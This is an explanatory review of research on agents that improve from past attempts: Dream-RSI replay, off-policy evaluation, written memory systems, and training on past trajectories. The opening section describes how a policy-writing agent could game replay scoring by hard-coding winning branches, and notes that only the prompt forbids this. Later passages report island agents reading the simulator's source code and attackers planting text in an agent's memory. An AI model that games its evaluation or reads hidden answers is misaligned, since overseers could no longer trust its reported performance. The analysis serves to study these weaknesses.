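Between versions, the policy-development agent can read a log of each replay that lists which attempts the policy chose and how they scored. The agent needs this log to find mistakes, such as giving up on a branch after an error that was easy to repair, but it also shows where the best attempts are. Zheng and colleagues therefore require the policy to base every decision only on what it has revealed so far. Their prompt bans the use of unrevealed scores, target scores and hard-coded identifiers of winning attempts, and the agent may not copy details of a stored tree into the policy.

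In the system as they describe it, software enforces some of these rules, while others depend on the agent following its instructions.

| Rule | What upholds it |
|---|---|
| The policy sees an attempt's score only after spending a call on it | The replay interface |
| A live search stays within a maximum number of branches and of attempts per branch | A check in the program that runs the search |
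| A plan for a search larger than the stored tree earns no replay reward | The replay scoring |
| The policy contains no identifiers or scores copied from stored trees | The prompt |
| The policy does not read stored trees or replay logs while it runs | The prompt |
| The policy does not base decisions on the running best score or the number of calls spent | The prompt |

The last rule most clearly depends on the agent obeying it. The interface gives the policy both numbers, and the agent's instructions tell it not to use them to choose where to search. Neither the prompt nor the description of the method mentions a program that checks the policy's code for hard-coded winners. A person reading the code might notice a line that opens C for no stated reason, but subtler memorising, such as a stopping threshold that happens to suit the stored trees, would be harder to spot.

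A change to the simulator could prevent some of this memorisation without relying on obedience to instructions. In the prompt's version of the interface, the policy names the branch it wants to open. In the paper's formal description, a request for a new branch always opens the earliest one that the policy has not yet seen, and only one can open per round. Under that rule, the memorising policy would have to open A and B before C, so it would need 4 calls in 4 rounds and would score 0.50, less than the honest policy. It could no longer go straight to the winning branch, though it could still memorise how far to follow each one.

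Testing each version on trees that the policy-development agent had never seen would also expose memorising. Dream-RSI uses the same trees to provide feedback and to choose the winning version.

### What "no worse" means

Zheng and colleagues point out that the chosen policy is "no worse than the current policy" in its average replay score on the stored trees. This is guaranteed because the current policy is one of the candidates, and the system picks the candidate with the highest average. If every rewrite scores lower, the system keeps the current policy.

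The guarantee covers only the average, so the new policy may do worse on some of the trees. Suppose the old policy scores 0.6 on each of two trees, while the new one scores 0.9 on one and 0.4 on the other. The new policy has the higher average, 0.65, but it would be a bad choice for any search that resembles the second tree.

A higher replay score also doesn't necessarily mean a better solution, because the score subtracts a penalty for each call made during the search. With a penalty of 0.01 per call and no bonus for parallel work, a policy that finds a solution of quality 1.0 in 60 calls scores 0.40. One that finds a solution of quality 0.9 in 20 calls scores 0.70 and replaces it. Developers may want this if calls are expensive, but whether it is an improvement depends on the penalty they chose.

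The guarantee also does not apply to new searches. Dream-RSI did better than its fixed starting policy on most of the tasks in the paper, but it did very slightly worse on a mathematical problem about autocorrelation, scoring 1.456375 against 1.456001, where lower is better. The selection rule could not have prevented this loss or a larger one, because it uses only past attempts.

### One recorded outcome where there could have been many

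A language model that starts twice from the same workspace will usually write two different programs. The results of the live search therefore depend partly on chance, and the tree records only one of the possible outcomes of each attempt.

In the example tree, C's second attempt scored 1.0. Suppose that refining C's first attempt leads to 1.0 only one time in ten and to 0.2 otherwise. A live search that tries this once would score 0.28 on average, but the simulator returns 1.0 every time. It would therefore reward any policy that tends to favour branches like C, even though the recorded score was a fluke. Conversely, if a promising branch happened to fail on its one recorded continuation, every replay will make it look not worth pursuing.

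Averaging over several trees reduces this problem, since the same fluke is unlikely to occur in all of them. At the end of the first cycle, however, the system has only one tree, and it uses that tree alone to make its first choice of a new policy. Picking the highest of several scores that all contain luck also tends to make the winner look better than it is.

The simulator also assumes that the result of an attempt depends only on what happened earlier on its own branch, but the coding agent's instructions tell it to read all previous proposals, including those on other branches. C's second attempt may have succeeded because the agent had read B's second attempt, which scored 0.8, and borrowed an idea from it. In a replay, a policy can go straight to C without opening B and still receive the 1.0, even though in a live search the agent would not yet have B's idea to borrow.

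The same instruction also makes old trees a poor guide to new searches because the agent's starting point changes. The coding agent produces the first tree with no earlier cycles to read about. By the sixth cycle, it has five trees of proposals to draw on and has probably used up the easy improvements. A policy that suits the early trees, where a few attempts per branch bring quick gains, may stop too soon once progress becomes slow and rare.

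### What off-policy evaluation requires

*Off-policy evaluation* means using data that one policy collected to estimate how well another would do. Researchers studied it long before language-model agents existed, partly because websites had the same problem. A news site that wants to try a new rule for choosing headlines has records of readers' clicks only for the headlines that the old rule showed them.

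Li, Chu, Langford and colleagues solved a version of this problem at Yahoo by replaying a log of visits (*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, 2011). A *contextual bandit* is a task in which an algorithm sees a situation (here, a visitor), picks one of several actions (an article to show) and learns the reward for that action only (whether the visitor clicked). The replay method goes through the log one visitor at a time and has the new algorithm choose an article. If the visitor saw that article, the method counts the result and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, it discards the record.

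The estimate is unbiased (right on average) if the site chose the logged articles uniformly at random and each visitor is independent of the others. The surviving records then look just like the ones the new algorithm would have collected. But the method discards most of the data. With 20 articles to choose from, about one record in 20 survives, so a log of a million visits yields about 50,000 useful records.

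If the choices in the log were random but not uniform, a common remedy is to give each record a weight:

estimated value = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here, n is the number of records, rᵢ is the reward in record i, π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action in that situation, and μ(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the old policy's probability of taking it. An action that the old policy rarely took but the new one prefers gets a large weight. If the old policy never took the action, μ is zero and no weight can make up for the missing records. The old policy must therefore have had some chance of doing whatever the new policy would do, a requirement called *coverage*.

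Coverage is much harder to achieve for a long series of decisions than for a single one. If a policy makes five decisions with 20 options each, a log of random choices will contain any particular sequence on average once in 3.2 million attempts.

Dream-RSI avoids this problem because it doesn't need whole sequences to match. It assumes that an attempt depends only on its own branch, so it can reorder the attempts in a recorded search, and any policy that reaches a recorded attempt can use it. Its replays therefore need far less data than the older method used at Yahoo. But the proof that Yahoo's method is unbiased doesn't apply to Dream-RSI, because its trees come from policies that chose their branches deliberately rather than at random, and the assumption about branches is at best approximately true.

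Coverage also gets worse as the policy becomes more selective. The starting policy explores every branch equally, so its tree records what happens to weak branches as well as strong ones. Later policies abandon branches that look weak, so their trees don't record where those branches would have led and can't reveal whether abandoning them was a mistake. Dream-RSI limits this problem by testing each version of the policy on every stored tree, which always includes the broad one from the first cycle.

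Learned simulators also have problems when recordings cover too few situations. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding Generalist World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025) covers 72 tasks in which agents control simulated bodies and robots from camera images. On many of them, simply fine-tuning a world model that had already learned from older recordings did not help an agent learn faster. The researchers traced this to recordings that did not sufficiently cover the situations in the new task. In tasks that were hard to explore, the agent could fail even when the model predicted the promising situations well, because the agent never reached them.

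Dream-RSI's simulator can't estimate the result of an untried action, and its scoring gives no reward to a plan for more branches, or longer ones, than the stored tree contains. Replays therefore can't show that a larger search would have found a better result. They also favour stopping early, because every stored tree has a known best attempt and any call after it is wasted. In a live search, the next attempt might always be the best so far.

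Zheng and colleagues evidently expected this problem, because they wrote a correction into the prompt. The policy-development agent must check the results of the last two or three live searches as well as the replays. If the live results have stopped improving, and a more patient policy finds better solutions in the replays with a reasonable amount of extra searching, the agent should make the policy a little more patient. If a patient policy has already failed to end the stagnation, the agent should make it a little less patient. Zheng and colleagues also warn the agent not to treat the best score in an old tree as a signal to stop.

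This correction affects how to interpret one of the paper's findings. On ConvDiv, the number of attempts per cycle fell from 110 to 50 while performance was improving, then rose again after progress stalled. The paper presents this as an adaptive pattern in the learned policy, but the prompt contains almost the same rule, so the pattern may partly reflect people's instructions. Although the agent is free to write the code, people have already decided much of the strategy, because the prompt also specifies how the policy should sort failures into types and divide each batch between strong branches and new ones.

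### Written advice as an alternative to replay

Zheng and colleagues also used ConvDiv to compare replay with a simpler use of the same history. They added a summary of earlier attempts to the coding agent's prompt for the next cycle, as advice about which directions looked promising. Under both Dream-RSI and the unchanging starting policy, the agent did worse with the advice than without it for the same number of calls. They attribute this to the advice pushing all the parallel branches towards similar ideas, which undermines the reason for having many branches.

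Adding conclusions about where the coding agent should look next lowered performance. This doesn't show that written history is harmful, because the agent's instructions already require it to read every earlier proposal in full, along with the measured results, and to work out why the unsuccessful ones failed.

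## Keeping lessons from past attempts in memory

Many agents rely on a written memory, which they add to after each attempt and read before the next. This requires no training, so it also works with commercial models whose weights the developer can't change. People can read the memory, correct it or delete part of it. But when the Dream-RSI team gave their coding agent a summary of its earlier attempts, the agent's search got worse.

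A stored lesson has no effect until the system puts it back in the model's prompt. It helps only if the system retrieves it at the right moment and the model acts on it.

### From a failed attempt to a lesson

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory for web and software agents that starts empty and grows as tasks arrive one by one. For example, a user might ask an agent in WebArena's practice shop for the most recent order that is still being processed. The failed attempt below is a real one from *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but the lesson and the follow-up task are made up for illustration.

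1. **Record.** The agent opens the account page and finds order 170 at the top of the list, with the status "Canceled". It decides that the user may want this order anyway and reports it. The system keeps the agent's actions and its reasoning, which stands in for the web pages because those are so long.
2. **Judge.** A language model reads the task and the record and labels the attempt a success or a failure. It has no answer key. Here it notices that a cancelled order is not being processed, and labels the attempt a failure.
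3. **Distil.** A language model turns the record into one or more lessons. From successes it extracts strategies that worked, and from failures it extracts pitfalls to avoid. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. A suitable title would be "Check an order's status before reporting it", and the explanation would tell the agent to go down the list until the status matches the request.
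4. **Store.** The system adds the lesson to the memory. It does not merge it with older lessons or remove any.
5. **Retrieve.** Later, a user asks for the total of their latest pending order. The system converts this request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the past tasks with the most similar embeddings. It fetches the lessons from those tasks.
6. **Apply.** The lessons go into the agent's instructions. If the agent follows them, it skips order 170 and reports order 189, which is pending.

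The later steps depend heavily on the judge. Another example from Zhao and colleagues shows, apparently unintentionally, how a judgment can be wrong. The task was to find the refund due on an order cancelled in 2022. The evaluation marked one attempt as successful because it gave the total of order 170, $365.42. But according to the example above, the customer placed order 170 in May 2023, so it could not have been cancelled in 2022. A judge that made this mistake while building a memory would store the attempt as a strategy that works, and the agent would consult it on later tasks. An attacker who can plant text in the memory can mislead the agent in the same way.

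### What agents store

The best-known early method is Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a critique of what it did and keeps the critique in memory for the next try. Later systems differ mainly in what they store and how they retrieve it.

The simplest alternative, used by a system named Synapse, is to keep whole trajectories so that the agent can follow a similar past attempt as a worked example. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts reusable routines from trajectories. Ouyang and colleagues argue that whole trajectories are too long and noisy, and that memories made only of successful routines leave out what an agent could learn from its failures. They compared these systems with ReasoningBank on about 680 WebArena tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

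| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Whole trajectories (Synapse) | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Routines (AWM) | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Distilled strategies (ReasoningBank) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |
| ReasoningBank, five attempts per task | 51.8 | 56.3 | 48.8 |

ReasoningBank added between 4.6 and 8.3 percentage points, while storing whole trajectories added between 0.9 and 1.6. Storing routines helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Claude performed slightly worse with them than with no memory. Since ReasoningBank's memory starts empty, its averages include early tasks, when the agent had few lessons.

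Agents with ReasoningBank also needed fewer steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average fell from 9.7 to 8.3 steps per task. These figures count only the agent's actions on the websites, not the additional model calls that judged attempts and wrote lessons.

In the last row, the agent made five attempts at each task and compared them before writing its lessons. A tactic that appears in several successful attempts is less likely to have worked by luck. This method added another 2.4 to 3.0 points but required roughly five times as many attempts.

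*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues for long, detailed lessons, unlike ReasoningBank's short, general ones. It supports this with a test of an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a language model rewrites the entire memory after each task. The test used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, such as email and a file system, that an agent operates by writing code. After 60 steps, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without any memory.

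Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. Their case study is evidence that one careless rewrite can erase a memory, but not of how often this happens.

The ACE system adds lessons to a playbook as short entries instead of rewriting the whole text, so a bad update can add a bad entry but can't wipe out the rest. One copy of a model attempts the task, a second works out what went right or wrong, and a third turns the findings into entries. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, adds them to the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and two counters for how often the agent has marked it as helpful or harmful. The program also compares the entries' embeddings and removes near-duplicates.

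They tested ACE on AppWorld with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. An agent without memory averaged 42.4% across four measures of success, and 46.0% with worked examples from the training set in its prompt. ACE improved accuracy by up to 17.1%, using only the feedback from running its code. This figure must be in percentage points, because Zhang and colleagues report that ACE's average matched that of the best system on the public leaderboard, 60.3%. ACE beat the competing methods by 10.6% on average across all their agent tests, and by 8.6% on two financial benchmarks.

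ReasoningBank and ACE used different models and benchmarks, so comparing these figures doesn't show whether short or long lessons are better. Both sets of results do show that the choice of what to write down matters a great deal. With the same model and experience, one form of memory can help while another does harm.

### Editing the notes of agents on an island

Most comparisons of this kind turn the whole memory on or off, but the MIT island study, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), removed single beliefs. Each agent had two files, one for knowledge and techniques and the other for a log of events. At the start of each hour, the agent's prompt contained the whole first file and a one-line summary of each event in the log, so the agent did not have to search for its main lessons.

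One agent learned a route in much the way Reflexion describes. In its first hour it tried and failed to reach the Spire, the island's highest point. It had recorded as a fact that the island's one rock could not be set down where it wanted. An hour later it tried again from higher ground, stacked two cubes on the rock, climbed the pile and jumped to the top. It then saved the technique in its notes. Eight of the 13 agents eventually reached the Spire.

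After 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the practised agents four one-hour tests and compared them with fresh copies. Both groups had the same model and instructions and differed only in their files, so any systematic advantage had to come from what the agents had written. The practised agents got about three times as many objects onto the Spire and were better at building many five-block towers. The island has 12 blocks, enough for two such towers, and building more requires throwing the rock hard enough to produce new blocks. Eight of the 13 practised agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the 13 fresh ones.

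The researchers then erased every mention of the rock technique from one agent's files. That agent's average fell from six towers to two, the most the original blocks allow, and its scores on the other three tests did not change. Few results in this field link a skill so directly to a particular piece of text.

On the fourth test, building the tallest single tower, practice brought no general advantage. Two practised agents built towers of only four blocks, shorter than the worst result among the fresh agents. One of the weakest builders was the agent with the mistaken note about throwing blocks into place, which the researchers later deleted. Another agent never wrote down that jumping while moving would get it onto the raised platforms, and it never stood on one, either in 30 hours of free exploration or in the tests.

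A true lesson can also do harm by drawing an agent away from a better method. Without its notes on the mid-jump throw, one agent took far longer to land a first block on the Spire, but it got more objects up there in the test that counted them. It probably went back to carrying objects up and setting them down, which is slower but more reliable.

To prevent some of these problems, the memory file included instructions for the agents to separate what they had verified from what they suspected, and to rewrite a belief as soon as they had disproved it. But the agents rarely deleted anything, and the files grew steadily. An agent also has little reason to test a belief that it has recorded as a fact. One agent concluded that the island's ring flew farther than a block because its shape was more aerodynamic, although the simulation contains no air.

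The researchers selected three agents for the editing experiments and ran each version of the files five times. The results show that written notes can carry a skill, but three hand-picked cases can't establish how many of an agent's notes matter. In early runs without a sandbox, some agents read the island's source code, which would have let them write down its rules without discovering them. The researchers had not asked for the mid-jump throw, which a coding model added while writing the simulator.

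### Whether agents use their lessons

If an agent relies on a lesson, damaging the lesson should change what the agent does. Zhao and colleagues applied this test to four memory systems, including ReasoningBank and Dynamic Cheatsheet, with 13 language models and nine benchmarks. They distinguish raw experience, meaning recorded trajectories, from condensed experience, meaning lessons drawn from them. They damaged each kind in several ways:

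- They removed the content but kept the heading that introduced it.
- They replaced it with material from an unrelated task or topic.
- In raw experience, they shuffled the order of the steps.
- In condensed experience, they broke up the sentences with error tags, or replaced them entirely with meaningless symbols.

In one experiment, agents depended much more on raw experience than on condensed lessons. A team of agents running on Qwen3-235B shared a memory that held both, and it completed 105 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld (78.4%). It completed 64 when the researchers swapped the example trajectories for irrelevant ones, and 104 when they replaced the condensed lessons with symbols. With the newer GPT-5.2, just shuffling the steps in the trajectories that the agents had recorded themselves reduced the number of completed tasks from 101 to 63.

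ReasoningBank stores lessons and no trajectories, so it can be used to test whether the agents ignored their lessons only because they also had full examples to copy. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of WebArena tasks, as Ouyang and colleagues would predict. But replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols made little difference, and in some cases the agent did slightly better. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Pro. Zhao and colleagues suspect that part of the benefit comes from superficial features, such as having a block of text in that position in the prompt. If they are right, the explanation given for ReasoningBank's gains is at least partly wrong, even though the gains are real.

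The test has weaknesses, and some of them exaggerate the contrast. In the paper's example of a lesson broken up with error tags, most of the advice is still readable, so an agent that followed it faithfully would behave much as before. The irrelevant trajectories could also do more damage than the irrelevant lessons, because they showed the agent a series of wrong actions to imitate, while the lessons were harmless statements about literature and art. That difference can't fully explain the contrast, because removing the content of the trajectories also lowered performance sharply. Another weakness is that the main results are success rates, which might not change even when a lesson changes the agent's behaviour.

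Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations for the neglect. First, the lessons are often too vague to guide a specific action. Second, the models give them little weight. When the researchers estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of several Qwen3 models, the condensed lessons scored low throughout, while the record of the current attempt dominated the later stages of processing. Third, for some tasks the model's existing knowledge is enough. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, an agent answered 62% correctly with its experience intact and between 63% and 65% after each kind of damage.

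Some lessons made agents fail. The researchers collected WebArena tasks in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, the most common problem was that the agent drifted away from the user's request and towards the subject of the lesson. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, half of the failures on map tasks happened because a lesson suggested what the agent would find and it jumped to a conclusion. The earlier example, in which the agent reported the cancelled order, is also one of the collected tasks. That agent had lessons from past attempts in its prompt. Without them, it skipped order 170 and found order 189.

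This seems hard to reconcile with the island, where deleting a few sentences could remove a skill. I expect the content of the notes explains much of the difference.

An island note contained information that no model could have known beforehand, such as that a hard throw of the rock produces new blocks. One lesson in the faithfulness study was to refine the query when a search returns unrelated results, which a capable model would probably do anyway. The two studies used different models and tests, so this is a conjecture, but it fits Zhao and colleagues' first and third explanations and ACE's emphasis on detail.

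### Lessons that fail to prevent a repeat

An agent may also use a lesson that is wrong. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models can explain a failure and whether agents can then avoid it. They collected 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores and travel planning. Two AI models annotated the failures, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the most important ones.

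The first test asks a model whether an attempt could have gone better, at which steps it went wrong, and why. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B both answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time, but a model could score 100% on it by always answering yes, because every attempt in the collection contains a failure. Both models answered all three questions correctly for fewer than 30% of the attempts. Their most common difficulty was explaining the failure.

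For the second test, Huang and colleagues gave the agent a recorded attempt that contained a certain type of failure, followed in some cases by several attempts without that type of failure. Then they placed it in a new attempt just before the point where a similar failure had occurred. The *failure avoidance rate* is the share of cases in which the agent did not repeat the mistake.

Reflexion did not do well. With Qwen3-32B, it avoided failures more often than an agent without memory on five of the six kinds of task, but by less than 2.5 percentage points on four of those five. Its overall task scores were lower than the memoryless agent's on four of the six. ReMem, a newer method that selects and consolidates its memories, raised the avoidance rate from 30.1% to 43.1% in the text adventures and from 15.4% to 27.4% in ALFWorld.

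An agent can complete more tasks while avoiding its old mistakes less often. In a set of grid-navigation tasks, ReMem raised the win rate from 4.9% to 33.5%, but its avoidance rate fell from 24.0% to 14.6%. In sampled cases where a human and an AI judge agreed on whether an agent had repeated a failure, the program that measures this matched them only 81.8% of the time, so differences of a point or two in avoidance rate mean little.

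The quality of the explanation did seem to matter. For errors confined to a single step, agents avoided the failure in 48.5% of cases when the underlying model had answered all three questions about it correctly, and in 37.3% of the other cases. When the model had found the right step but misunderstood the mistake, agents avoided the failure only about 21% of the time, as calculated from the group sizes that Huang and colleagues report. A wrong explanation of the right step may lead the agent to make further mistakes. But this is a correlation, and these failures may have been harder to avoid in the first place.

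Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as other experience accumulates. In the text adventures, a method called EvoTest avoided 48.1% of failures when it faced the same situation again immediately, but only 16.7% after nine unrelated attempts. ReMem's rate barely changed, from 37.0% to 36.4%. But the rate for the agent without memory, which had no lessons to forget, also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%. The percentages after nine attempts appear to come from about a dozen cases each, so chance or harder cases could explain much of the decline.

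The evidence on transfer includes two reflections on the same text adventure, a murder mystery in which entering the restaurant too early is fatal. One lists the directions to take from each room and describes the restaurant as a trap. The other contains instructions to examine any object the agent receives, read every document and avoid exits that have led to death before. The first may save an agent that returns to the same room, but it is useless in a different game.

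When the lesson came from a different game and the test followed immediately, all six memory methods scored below the memoryless agent's 23.9%. AutoSkill, which saves its lessons as reusable skills, avoided the old type of failure more often than any other method, in 46.2% of cases. It also had the lowest score, 17.6%, which is possible because an agent can avoid a known mistake by doing something else just as unhelpful.

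Detailed notes can change an agent's behaviour, as they did on the island, but they may mislead it elsewhere. General advice applies more widely, but agents seem more likely to ignore it. Zhao and colleagues suggest supplying lessons only when the task and the agent's uncertainty warrant them, instead of placing them in every prompt. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting several agents share their discoveries, because each had recorded different false beliefs, or none. Neither group tested its suggestion. Until someone does, a person may have to read the notes to find false lessons, which is possible when the agent records its lessons in plain text.

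## Training the model on its own past attempts

An agent can also learn from its records by training on them, which changes the weights of the underlying model. A lesson stored in the weights takes up no room in the prompt and doesn't have to be retrieved at the right moment. But the model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so an update meant to improve one skill can damage others.

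### The replay buffer

Lin's experience replay became standard in later reinforcement learning in the form of the *replay buffer*, a store of limited size that the agent fills as it works. Training repeats three operations:

1. **Store.** After each step, the agent saves the state, its action, the reward and the next state. When the buffer is full, the newest step replaces the oldest.
2. **Sample.** The program draws a small random batch of steps from the buffer. The system that learned Atari games at DeepMind in 2015 drew 32 at a time from the last million.
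3. **Update.** The learning algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the model's errors on that batch.

Consecutive steps resemble each other, so a network that trained on them in order would keep adjusting to the current level of a game and forget what it had learned on the previous one. Sampling at random from the buffer mixes old situations with new ones, which protects against forgetting as well as saving effort.

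### Why old attempts mislead a changed policy

A record of which page a button opens stays accurate as the agent changes, unless the website changes too. But the success rate of the agent's past attempts can become outdated, because it describes the policy the agent was using at the time.

Suppose a shopping agent can either refine its search or open the first result. In 100 recorded attempts, the old policy refined 80 times and succeeded in 20 of them. It opened the first result 20 times and succeeded in 15 of them, so its overall success rate was 35%. The new policy refines in 20% of attempts and opens the first result in 80%, so the old average is a poor guide to how often the new policy will succeed.

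The weight from off-policy evaluation, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, corrects for this. Its usual name in training is the *importance ratio*. Here it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for refining and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for opening the first result. The weighted success rate is

(20 × 0.25 + 15 × 4) / 100 = 0.65

The new policy would succeed 65% of the time if each action kept its success rate. But 60 of those 65 percentage points come from 15 attempts, and one more lucky success of the same kind would raise the estimate by four points. The ratios multiply over a long attempt, so thirty steps with a ratio of 1.1 give a combined weight of about 17, and thirty with a ratio of 0.9 give about 0.04.

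Training algorithms therefore limit the ratio. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, use a common version that gives each token the agent wrote the value

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the importance ratio, and the *advantage* A is positive if the attempt did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, a token whose ratio has reached 4 counts as 1.2. Raising its probability further does not increase the objective, so the token no longer contributes to the update. Clipping keeps one batch of old attempts from moving the policy too far, but it makes the correction for using old attempts inexact. Token-by-token ratios also do not account for the different situations a changed policy reaches, so developers usually collect fresh attempts after a few updates.

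The advantage in this formula comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm for language models. The agent makes several attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the group's average return from each attempt's return, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's returns. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, their returns don't differ, so the agent learns nothing from them and the computation is wasted.

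### Getting more from failures and surprises

In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described a way for agents to learn from failed attempts. Their agents received a goal along with each state. If a robot arm was supposed to push a puck to one spot but pushed it to another, the system stored the attempt twice, once as a failure with the original goal and once as a success with the spot where the puck stopped as the goal. The second copy is an accurate record of how to reach that spot because the physics of pushing doesn't depend on the goal.

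"Hindsight Experience Replay" illustrates relabelling failed attempts with the goals they did reach, using a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit of a string at a time and earns credit only for matching a target string exactly. The agent learned to solve strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. The method needs failures that would have been successes at some other reasonable goal. An agent that bought a red shirt instead of a blue one has produced a good example of buying a red shirt, but an agent that got stuck on the login page has produced very little to learn from.

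Uniform sampling often replays steps the model already predicts well, so a program can instead use *prioritised sampling*, which draws the other steps more often. Kauvar and colleagues at Stanford developed a version named *Curious Replay* (2023) for agents that practise inside a world model. It gives each stored step a priority by adding a term that starts high and shrinks each time the program samples the step, which favours new experience, to a term that grows with the world model's error on that step, which favours surprising experience. In Crafter, a simple survival game, this raised Dreamer 3's average score from 14.5 to 19.4. However, a step that is unpredictable because of chance also keeps a high error, so the program may keep replaying it when the model has nothing left to learn from it.

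### Learning from the actions an expert did not take

Many websites give no signal of whether an agent has succeeded, so there is no reward to train on. The usual substitute is imitation, in which the model learns to copy an expert's actions. This training doesn't show the model what other actions would have done, and after a mistake the model may reach a page that no expert visited.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, a project of Meta and Ohio State University, fill this gap with the agent's own actions. At each state in an expert's recording, the untrained agent proposes several alternatives. The system carries out each one and records the state that follows, such as an error message after an invalid date. The team then trains on these results in one of two ways:

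- In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the state that follows each action, and afterwards learns to imitate the expert. The same weights do both, so there is no separate simulator.
- In *self-reflection*, the model compares the results of its alternatives with the result of the expert's action and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action. In a shop, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt exceeds the user's $20 budget.

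The team tested both methods with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments. Both methods beat imitation with every model in every environment. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's success rates, in per cent, in six of the environments.

| Environment | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
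| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Tau-Bench (tool use) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Self-reflection helped most where a plan had to satisfy several constraints. World modelling did well in WebShop, whose pages respond predictably. World modelling also raised the same model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1% in unfamiliar ALFWorld settings, a larger gain than in familiar settings.

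One comparison isolates the value of seeing the results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had the model write reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, then trained it on those reasons. Success in WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%, which they attribute to invented facts in the reasons. A model trained on its own explanations can evidently become much worse unless something outside the model constrains them.

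The method doesn't need rewards, but it still needs demonstrations from people or a stronger system, though fewer than imitation does. On WebShop, training with an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation of the full set. The method also needs an environment that can return to each of the expert's states, and a live booking site can't undo a purchase. Where rewards were available, the researchers then trained the agents with GRPO, and those that had started with early experience performed better in the end than those that had started with imitation.

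### A second attempt that the model learns to make first

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed attempt contributes one number. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, a collaboration between Microsoft and two American universities, have the agent use the failure immediately. For each training task:

1. The model makes an attempt and receives written feedback and a reward.
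2. If the reward is below a threshold, the model writes a reflection on what to change. It can consult earlier reflections that led to success.
3. The model makes a second attempt with the reflection in its prompt. The reflection earns the same reward as this attempt.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and the reflection.
5. If the second attempt earned a reward, the model also trains to produce it from the task alone, with the reflection removed.

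The last step is a form of *distillation*, training one model, or one version of a model, to reproduce another's output. It lets the finished agent act on the lesson without writing a reflection first. It also creates an off-policy problem, because the model wrote the second attempt with help that is missing from the training example. The researchers use clipping and similar measures to keep training stable.

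They compared the method with GRPO in three environments. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses an icy grid with holes in it. In Sokoban, it solves puzzles by pushing boxes, and in HotpotQA, it answers questions that require several searches. The agents were not told the rules of the two games. To keep the computation similar, they gave agents ten attempts per task under GRPO, and five first attempts and five second attempts under the new method. The table gives the average final reward, out of a maximum of 1.

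| Model and task | GRPO | Full method | No stored reflections | No reflection at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

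The "81%" gain in the paper's abstract is the rise from 0.06 to 0.87 in Sokoban. GRPO learns almost nothing on tasks of this kind, because nearly every attempt fails. The last column gives results for a variant in which the model saw the raw record of its first attempt and a general instruction to improve before making its second. This variant reached 0.59 in Sokoban, so about two thirds of the largest gain did not require a written reflection. In FrozenLake, however, Qwen scored much lower with this variant than with GRPO.

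Storing reflections made little difference in most cases, and the Olmo model did slightly better in Sokoban without storing them. Shi and colleagues suspect that a model that reflects poorly stores early mistakes and then keeps using them.

### Rewards for partial progress

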